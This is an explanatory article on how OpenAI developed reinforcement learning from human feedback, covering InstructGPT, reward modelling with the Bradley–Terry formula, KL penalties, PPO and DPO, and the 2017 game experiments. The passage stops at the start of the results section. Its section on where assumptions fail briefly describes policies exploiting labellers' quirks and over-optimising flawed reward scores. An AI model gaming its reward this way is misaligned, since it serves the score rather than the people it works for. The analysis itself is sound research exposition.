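# How reinforcement learning from human feedback began at OpenAI and became central to chat models

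## What RLHF is and how it came to OpenAI's chat models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People see two outputs for the same input and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to build an automatic scorer, then train the model to produce outputs that score well. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result, such as a clear summary or a useful reply, but cannot write down a rule for producing one. Researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, a laboratory within Google's parent company, applied it to video games and simulated robots in 2017. OpenAI then applied it to language models, and the method became widely known after the company released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of "post-training",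 the steps that turn a raw language model into a usable product.

### GPT-3 and the problem of following instructions

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. To generate text, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was a very large language model, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it to predict the next token across a large body of internet text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

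A base model continues text, and the continuation is not always an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3, says that GPT-3 could do many tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully. It also gives an example of GPT-3 failing to follow an instruction. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 produced four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. This is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could well come from a list of exercises on a web page, but it is useless as a reply to a person.

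The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), has a similar example in French. The prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. When asked what a certain list was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four lettered options, as if continuing a quiz. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the failure but did not select among the outputs, so the examples don't show how common it was. They add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so it had the ability, but users could not rely on it.

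Users learned to work around this. One common trick was the few-shot prompt, which places a few worked examples before the real question so that the most likely continuation is another answer in the same pattern. Because of such workarounds, customers of the ordinary GPT-3 models seldom sent plain instructions. OpenAI needed these when it began work on InstructGPT, so it paid people to write them.

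Ouyang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and a bigger model is not automatically better at following instructions. Later base models have the same problem. Lambert's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

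### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. The obvious way to fine-tune a base model to follow instructions is to show it examples of people following them. A person reads a prompt and writes a good answer, called a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate a collection of demonstrations, still by next-token prediction. The people who write demonstrations are called labellers, and they also judge models' outputs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

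Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and later led its work on RLHF for language models, had already argued on his blog against relying only on imitation. The blog was about "AI control", the problem of keeping AI systems doing what people want. In a post that survives on Arbital as *Efficient feedback*, he considered a system that answers questions. He argued that training it to imitate human answers treats every other answer as worthless, however good it is. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, when it might do better to use plain mechanical language, admit ignorance of some common-sense fact, or give an incomplete answer and make the gap obvious. And in a long conversation, the system meets situations that the demonstrations never covered, because users respond differently to a machine's mistakes than to a person's.

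Christiano's alternative was to let the system answer and have a person judge its answer. Demonstrations can be used to train any number of models, but a judgement applies to one model's output at one stage of its training, so people have to make new judgements as the model changes. Christiano proposed training a second model, an "evaluator", to predict the person's judgements, so that it could do most of the judging.

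The idea fits well with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and for a language model, the action is the text it writes. In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. An explanation of the moon landing has no such score, so the evaluator, which RLHF researchers call the reward model, supplies one.

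A comparison is one labeller's judgement of which of two or more outputs for the same input is better. Christiano thought that asking for a mark out of ten instead was a poor choice. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, on Arbital, he imagined himself as the rater and found that he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was. His judgement depended on what the system was capable of and what else it might have done. Marks would also have to reflect slight differences in quality while staying consistent from one judgement to the next, and those two demands conflict. Comparisons avoid most of these problems. They help most early in training, when every output is bad and would get much the same low mark. They also keep working as the system improves, whereas someone would have to keep resetting a scale of marks.

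In RLHF, labellers compare outputs that a model has written for the same input. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons to give higher scores to the kind of output labellers prefer. The policy then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores. Labellers can then compare the improved policy's outputs, starting the cycle again.

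For InstructGPT, OpenAI first put GPT-3 through SFT and used the result as the starting policy for this loop. Many descriptions use the name RLHF for both stages. Lambert, for instance, counts training a model that can follow questions as the first of RLHF's three steps. In the stricter sense, RLHF begins with the comparisons. The distinction affects how much credit the method deserves, because an improvement in the finished model may come from the demonstrations, the comparisons, or a better base model.

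The "human" in the name refers to the particular people who made the comparisons, following instructions that the company wrote. The reward model predicts their choices. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### From 2015 to ChatGPT

The main public steps were these:

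- 2015: Christiano publishes his first post on the idea.
- June 2017: Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish a paper on RLHF in Atari games and simulated robotics.
- September 2019: OpenAI researchers publish experiments that apply the method to text, using GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3.
- 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a base model with no RLHF.
- September 2020: Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, apply RLHF to summaries.
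- 27 January and 4 March 2022: OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default model in its API, the service through which customers' software uses its models, and then posts the paper.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

The 2015 date relies on Christiano's own account in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). The copies of his early posts on Arbital are undated, so they don't show which came first.

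This list combines two lines of work. One produced larger and larger base models. The other, motivated by safety, started in games and moved to text. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's post accompanying the 2017 paper, presented the research as the work of the company's safety team and as a step towards AI systems that can learn human goals. Three of the collaborators, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, were at DeepMind. Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he and Ryan Lowe led the InstructGPT team. Christiano worked on the 2017, 2020 and 2022 papers. Ouyang and colleagues say that they followed the procedure of the 2019 and 2020 text experiments. The biggest change was in the range of tasks, which grew from writing in a particular style or summarizing to whatever customers asked for.

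Customers were using InstructGPT models before OpenAI published its work on them. OpenAI gave customers an early version in January 2021, trained only on demonstrations, and used their prompts to it in training later models. InstructGPT became the default in January 2022, and OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend) to a product. OpenAI had therefore already used RLHF in a product before ChatGPT, though ChatGPT was the first such product that most of the public had heard of.

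### What kinds of record survive

The evidence about this history comes in several forms, and they are good for different things.

Research papers with data are the best evidence on whether the training works. Researchers can train several models from the same base model in different ways and ask labellers which outputs they prefer, so a difference in preference has few possible causes. These studies are limited mainly in how well their results generalize. They show what the study's labellers preferred on the study's prompts, and the model in the paper may differ from the one on sale. In a footnote to the January 2022 post, OpenAI disclosed that the InstructGPT models in its API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback but by a slightly different method. The InstructGPT paper is therefore strong evidence about the method but somewhat weaker evidence about the product. The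 evidence about ChatGPT is weaker still, because OpenAI published no comparable paper on it.

Company posts are useful because they establish dates and record what a company chose to announce and how it explained its choices at the time, which later accounts tend to simplify. But posts are also advertisements, and launch announcements usually describe training methods too briefly for anyone to check.

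The participants' recollections cover what papers leave out, such as motives, delayed plans, and what people expected before they knew the outcome. They are much less reliable on causes. Christiano wrote his account in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, to answer critics who thought RLHF research had done more harm than good by speeding up AI development. Because he had taken part in the work but was also defending it, his testimony on what the team did deserves more weight than his estimate of how much it mattered, though the estimate may still be right.

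Usage figures can show that people wanted ChatGPT and how quickly they took it up, but not why, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The underlying model was newer than the original GPT-3, the company had trained it for conversation, and anyone could try it for free on a web page.

Independent researchers can check a company's own results by putting the same questions to several released models and comparing the answers. They generally cannot examine the intermediate steps of training, including the reward model used to shape a chat model's behavior. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that finished chat models get heavy scrutiny from inside and outside the companies, while developers have rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

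## How a comparison becomes a training signal

A comparison records only which output a labeller preferred, but reinforcement learning requires a number for each output. Psychologists and statisticians worked out how to turn comparisons into scores decades before language models existed, and RLHF uses their method almost unchanged.

### Putting preferences on a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), proposed a way to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Someone who compares the same two samples several times will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone explained this by supposing that each sample has a typical position on a scale of excellence, and that the impression it makes varies around that position in a bell curve. The person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression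 at the time. If two samples are far apart on the scale, the better one nearly always wins, and if they are close, each wins about half the time. The distance can therefore be estimated from the share of wins. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, a sample that wins 69% of the time lies about 0.7 units above its rival, where one unit is the standard deviation of the impressions.

RLHF mostly uses a slightly different model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley had become interested in the problem through tests of taste and smell. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains it, each item has a positive "worth", and the chance that a person prefers A to B is A's share of their combined worth:

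P(A beats B) = worth(A) / (worth(A) + worth(B))

Bradley illustrates this with a test in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The model estimated the versions' worths at 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, respectively. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the model predicts about 116. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but the model predicts that version 3 would win about 62% of the time. A reward model depends on the same kind of inference, since labellers can compare only a tiny fraction of the outputs a language model might write.

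It is convenient to replace each worth with its natural logarithm, which we can call the score, r. The formula then becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives a probability near 1, and a large negative difference gives one near 0.

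*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper on games and simulated robots, used this model and compared it to Elo ratings in chess. Just as the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other, the difference between the scores of two pieces of behaviour predicts how likely a person is to prefer one of them. According to Bradley, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the model, in 1929, for chess competitions, before Elo ratings existed.

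Christiano and colleagues also describe their formula as a special case of a choice rule associated with the psychologist Duncan Luce. Under Luce's rule, the chance of picking an option from a set of any size is its worth divided by the total worth of the set. OpenAI used Luce's rule with four options in its first experiments on text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs to get more information from each prompt they read.

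The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models differ only in the shape of the random variation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula follows if each option's score has an independent random error from the somewhat lopsided Gumbel distribution instead of Thurstone's bell curve. The difference hardly matters in practice, and Bradley cites a study of typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) adds that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest model of paired comparisons by one explicit measure. This is a good reason to try it first, but it isn't evidence that people's judgments follow the model.

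### Fitting the reward model

A statistician can estimate a separate worth for each item in a taste test of four, but a language model can write practically endless outputs, so the reward model has to compute a score from the text. To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the layer's input is the representation at the last token. This number is r(x, y), the score of output y for prompt x.

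Training adjusts the network so that its scores predict the labellers' choices. For each comparison, the error, or loss, is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred output) − r(x, rejected output))

The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Minimising the average loss therefore finds the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

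Suppose the reward model gives output A a score of 1.2 and output B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69. If the labeller does prefer A, the loss is −log(0.69), or about 0.37. To reduce the loss, A's score should rise and B's should fall, each in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. With a step size of one, A would move to 1.51 and B to 0.09, and the predicted probability would rise to 0.81.

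If the labeller prefers B, the loss is −log(0.31), or about 1.17, and the update is larger and goes the other way. A would fall by 0.69 to 0.51, and B would rise by the same amount to 1.09. Surprising judgements therefore change the scores more than predictable ones. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the network's parameters, not the two scores directly, so one comparison also shifts the scores of similar outputs. This lets the reward model score text that nobody has judged, though those scores may be wrong.

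The loss depends only on the difference between scores. If A scored 101.2 and B 100.4, the predicted probability and the loss would be the same as before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if that amount differs between prompts. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices cannot show whether an answer that scores 1.2 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 0.4 on another.

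Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point. Thurstone set one specimen at zero, and Bradley and Terry required the worths to add up to one. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues did much the same, using outputs from the starting model to set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1. The comparisons do determine the spacing between scores, so rescaling changes the predictions, while shifting does not. Doubling both scores in the example, to 2.4 and 0.8, would raise the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83. A standard scale is still useful because the next stage of training weighs the score against a penalty.

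### The KL penalty and the best possible policy

Once there is a reward model, a developer could simply train the policy to get the highest average score. Ziegler and colleagues expected this to produce incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y in response to x, ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting policy), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write y, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β. If the policy is less likely to write y, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

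The average of this log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π, ρ) = sum over y of π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for passages of 24 tokens. That is about 0.4 nats per token, so the policy gave a typical token it wrote about 1.5 times the probability the reference model gave it.

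Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, because spreading probability over many outputs lowers the divergence. It keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score. In their style experiments, where labellers judged only whether a passage was, for example, cheerful, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

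With the penalty in place, it is possible to work out exactly which policy is best. For a single prompt, the aim is to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence. Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and define a new policy q:

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

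r(x, y) = β log(q(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z

Now substitute this for r in the penalised reward R. The terms containing ρ cancel, leaving β log Z − β log(π(y|x) / q(y|x)). Averaged over the policy's outputs, this is:

average penalised reward = β log Z − β KL(π, q)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is smallest when π and q are identical, because the KL divergence is then zero. So q is the best policy. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(score/β).

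As an example, suppose there are only three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. The best policy for different values of β is:

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 | under 0.001 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | under 0.001 |
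| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | over 0.999 |

At β = 1, the weights before division are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.718 and 0.1 × 7.389, which add up to 2.154. The resulting policy has an average score of 1.06 and a KL divergence of 0.30, for a net reward of about 0.77. The unchanged reference model would have a net reward of 0.5. Always giving the third answer would score 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a net reward of −0.30. Under the best policy, all three answers have the same penalised reward, 0.77, so moving probability between them would not increase the net reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty is so weak that the policy gives the third answer almost every time.

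Since the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, an output with zero probability stays at zero. In this idealised form, RLHF only raises or lowers the probability of outputs that the starting model could already write. This limit is loose in principle, because a language model gives almost any text some probability, but it helps explain why the quality of the starting model matters so much.

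### Proximal policy optimization

The formula for q is impractical for generating text, because computing Z means scoring every possible output. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10^112 possible passages of 24 tokens. Developers also can't train the policy by following the slope of the reward directly, because a language model picks discrete tokens, so the text does not change smoothly with the model's parameters. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to move the policy gradually towards q.

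OpenAI's usual algorithm for this was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for games and simulated robots. Applied to text, one round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each output, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The difference between the reward that followed and this estimate is the advantage. A positive advantage means that a token led to a better result than expected.
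4. The software adjusts the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, usually passing over the same batch several times. It also trains the value function to make better estimates.

The last step is risky because the advantages describe text that the old policy wrote. They become less informative as the policy changes, so repeated updates on one batch can wreck the policy. PPO limits this risk by "clipping", which means it takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding changes that push the ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy gave a token with a positive advantage a probability of 0.10, raising that probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing for that batch. Clipping does not limit corrections, so if an update has made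 a token with a positive advantage less likely, the objective still fully rewards reversing that change.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without any limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. With clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, it was 0.82. The best version that used a KL penalty instead of clipping reached 0.74. That penalty measured the distance from the policy as it was before the current batch, while the one in RLHF measures the distance from the original reference model. RLHF with PPO therefore uses clipping to limit how far the policy moves on each batch and a KL penalty to limit how far it drifts over the whole of training.

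PPO does not necessarily reach the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward function, estimating the optimum by sampling many passages from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training passages, the number used in their main experiments, the policy was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The formula for q therefore describes the policy that training approaches, and a developer who stops early will get a policy closer to the reference model than the optimal policy for the chosen β is.

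### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that the same formula allows developers to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They called their method direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the rearranged equation above, which expresses the score of an output in terms of the best policy:

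r(x, y) = β log(q(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z

The difficult part is Z, but Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. When one score is subtracted from the other, Z cancels:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β log(q(A|x) / ρ(A|x)) − β log(q(B|x) / ρ(B|x)))

The three-answer example confirms this. At β = 1, the log ratio is 1.23 for the third answer and 0.23 for the second. The difference is 1, the same as the gap between their scores.

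DPO puts the policy being trained in place of q and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on the comparisons. The language model then serves as its own reward model, since β times the log ratio is an implicit score. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit score is zero and every predicted probability is 0.5. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the implicit scores rank the pair wrongly. This weighting turned out to be important, because when Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without it, the model could degenerate into repeating one word.

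Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as or better than RLHF with PPO on models of up to six billion parameters. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO trains on new outputs that the reward model scores throughout training. DPO was published after ChatGPT's release and played no part in its origins, but it shows that a model can learn from comparisons under a KL penalty without reinforcement learning.

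### Where the assumptions fail

These derivations hold only if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the strong assumption that a preference is a difference between two numbers on one scale that everyone shares. The idea that all preferences can be measured goes back through economics to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, according to Lambert and colleagues. They note that some economists reject it because people also have preferences about their own preferences. They add that what people want changes over time, while a reward function always returns the same value for the same input.

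Bradley and Terry's 1952 article already included an example of judges who did not share a scale. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the pork from diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten. Combined, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and a statistical test on these pooled results shows no sign that diet matters, but a test for disagreement between the judges does show a difference. Thurstone had also warned that his method was safe for a group of judges only if the group was not divided by prejudices for or against particular features.

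Labellers of text often disagree. When several researchers on the 2019 text project judged the same sets of four outputs, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on the tone of a passage and 46% on summaries. Some of this disagreement is noise in judging outputs of similar quality, which the model allows for, but some may be a real difference in taste. Pairwise comparisons can't separate the two. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of judge requires rankings of three or more answers.

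When labellers' preferences differ, the reward model averages them, which can override the majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers as a Borda count does, by their average share of wins against all the alternatives. Suppose three labellers in five rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats C every time and beats A 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. If the data contain equal numbers of each pair, the reward model will give B the highest score, although most labellers prefer A to B. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. The outcome also depends on how the data are collected. The paper cites another result in which the majority's choice wins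 if a single person judges each pair.

The model also assumes that errors are independent. Thurstone saw that the impressions made by two handwriting samples might be correlated. A judge in a generous mood will rate both more highly, and a very fine sample may make the one beside it look worse. He noted that if the correlation could differ for every pair, there would always be more unknowns than equations, so he had to assume that it was constant. RLHF makes the stronger assumption that it is zero.

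Errors that labellers share or repeat are a more serious problem for RLHF. Random slips average out as comparisons accumulate, but a habit, such as choosing whichever answer sounds more confident, does not. More data will only make the reward model better at predicting the habit. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their policies had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that testing with the same labellers might not reveal this. Random slips don't quite fit the formula either, because it predicts that errors disappear when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never goes above 95%.

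Recent theoretical work has focused most on the assumption that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Giving each answer a single score guarantees this, but a group's choices can violate it. Suppose a third of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues use these proportions to show that no set of scores can fit them. Each two-thirds preference requires a score difference of log 2, so the three differences from A to B, B to C, and C back to A would add up to 3 log 2, but they must add up to zero. The reward model can do no better than score all three answers equally and predict a 50% chance that either answer in a pair will be preferred.

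That assumes labellers compare every pair equally often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that, in a case like this, the fitted scores depend on which comparisons are in the data. If labellers compared only A with B and B with C, the reward model would place A two steps of log 2 above C and predict that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

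A bigger or better reward model would not remove the problem. Dong and colleagues divide the reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from failing to distinguish between answers that people judge differently, and shrinks as the model's internal representation of text becomes more detailed. The other comes from cycles, and tends to grow because a model that distinguishes more answers has to fit more contradictory comparisons. In experiments on simulated data and three real data sets, including ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

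It is less clear how much cycles matter in practice. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that, under general preferences, the probability of at least one cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of labellers grows. But one cycle among many answers may do little harm. Bradley, after long experience with food and consumer tests, reported that the model usually fitted well, and that when it failed, one item often had some characteristic that the others lacked. Open-ended text varies more than products such as pork or carbon paper, so such failures are probably more common with text, though none of this work measures how much worse they made a chat model.

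Researchers have proposed alternatives to a single score. One is a model that takes two answers at once and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent cycles. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers to be ranked. Nash learning from human feedback instead treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to write the answer that people prefer. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains, the solution is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

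Even if labellers agreed perfectly, the reward model could still be wrong about outputs unlike any they had compared. Suppose the reference model would write a certain bad answer once in a million attempts. Labellers will almost certainly never see it, so its score is a guess. If the reward model wrongly gives it a 2 when every ordinary answer scores 0, the formula for the best policy makes it about seven times as likely at β = 1, so it remains very rare. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is exp(20), or about 485 million, and the policy will write the bad answer more than 99% of the time. Optimising the score therefore favours the answers that the reward model overrates most, and later experiments on summaries measured this over-optimisation.

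OpenAI used values of β in this dangerous range. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.1 on one data set and 0.03 on another, so the penalty alone would not have prevented this kind of failure if training had reached the optimum. They also guarded against it by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and refitting the reward model 19 times during training.

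## Experiments in games and simulated robots

Researchers had trained programs on human judgements for years before 2017, but only on problems small enough for one person to supervise closely. Christiano and colleagues tested whether the approach could work with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network may need thousands of hours of practice. Games and simulated robots suited the test because they come with a score, known as the true reward. The researchers could hide this score from the policy during training, then use it to measure what the policy had learned.

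### Earlier work on small problems

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, described a way for a person to train a program by signalling approval or disapproval as it worked. The program fits a model of the trainer's signals and takes the action it expects the trainer to like most. It does not plan ahead, because an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had nine people train programs to play Tetris using two keys on a keyboard. By their third game, the programs averaged about 66 lines per game, while an earlier learning method had needed some 120 games to reach 50. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

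The trainer had to watch the program play, and most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game. That was long enough for Tetris, where the program made less than one move per second and learned only the weights in a linear formula. Training a neural network this way could take thousands of hours, too long for anyone to watch. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, so the same key press means different things at different times.

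Other researchers asked for comparisons instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups introduced independently in 2011. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, tested the idea in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. They were interested in robot swarms, where an expert can recognise when the swarm behaves well but cannot demonstrate the behaviour or write a reward for each robot.

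*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes their next system, which asked whether each new attempt was better than the best so far and chose its attempts to make the answers as useful as possible. After about 15 answers, it caught up with a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. However, the answers came from a formula rather than a person. In a simulation of cancer treatment, for example, the formula chose whichever treatment ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Each judgement also covered a whole attempt, which would take a person much longer to watch than a short clip. *Programming by Feedback* (Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues, 2014) later allowed for users with limited competence.

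Christiano and colleagues took the idea of using short clips from *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, and closely followed its way of asking for judgements. Wilson and colleagues had also used an automated expert, which compared each clip with what a hand-designed policy would have done. Their four tasks, such as balancing a bicycle, were small enough for policies with at most 100 parameters that used features the researchers had chosen. Both clips in a pair had to begin from the same situation, so the method needed a simulator that could start from any position.

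By 2017, researchers had tested scores from real people and comparisons from simulated judges, both on simple tasks. Christiano and colleagues combined comparisons from real people with deep neural networks. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano's group still called this preference-based reinforcement learning, and the name RLHF came later.

### The 2017 system

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy played the game or moved the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted. In the second, the software cut pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. In the third, the reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far. The policy therefore didn't have to wait for a person to respond.

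Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The labeller could choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average. The software counted a tie as half a win for each clip and discarded pairs marked "can't tell". The reward model gave a reward to each moment, and the sum of these rewards was the clip's score in the loss function described in the previous section. A judgement about a whole clip could therefore help train the model to reward individual moments.

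The software trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, with the 10% allowance for random answers mentioned earlier. The policy received the average of their rescaled predictions. To choose which pairs to show people, the software drew ten candidate pairs for every pair it showed and picked those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

The researchers also had to keep the policy from learning the goal from sources other than the feedback. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They removed the signals that a game had ended or a robot had fallen, because ending an attempt when the player dies would reveal that dying matters.

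Labellers got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and an instruction to choose the clip in which better things happened. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Some of the guidance was quite exact. For Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, labellers were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. Because the researchers had already put the goals of these standard tasks into words, the experiments tested whether a policy could learn a stated goal from people's comparisons, and left open whether the method could capture a goal that nobody can spell out.

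### Results

Christiano and colleagues trained some policies on comparisons from people and others on comparisons from a simulated judge that always picked the clip with more true reward. The results with the simulated judge showed how well the method could work when every comparison was correct.

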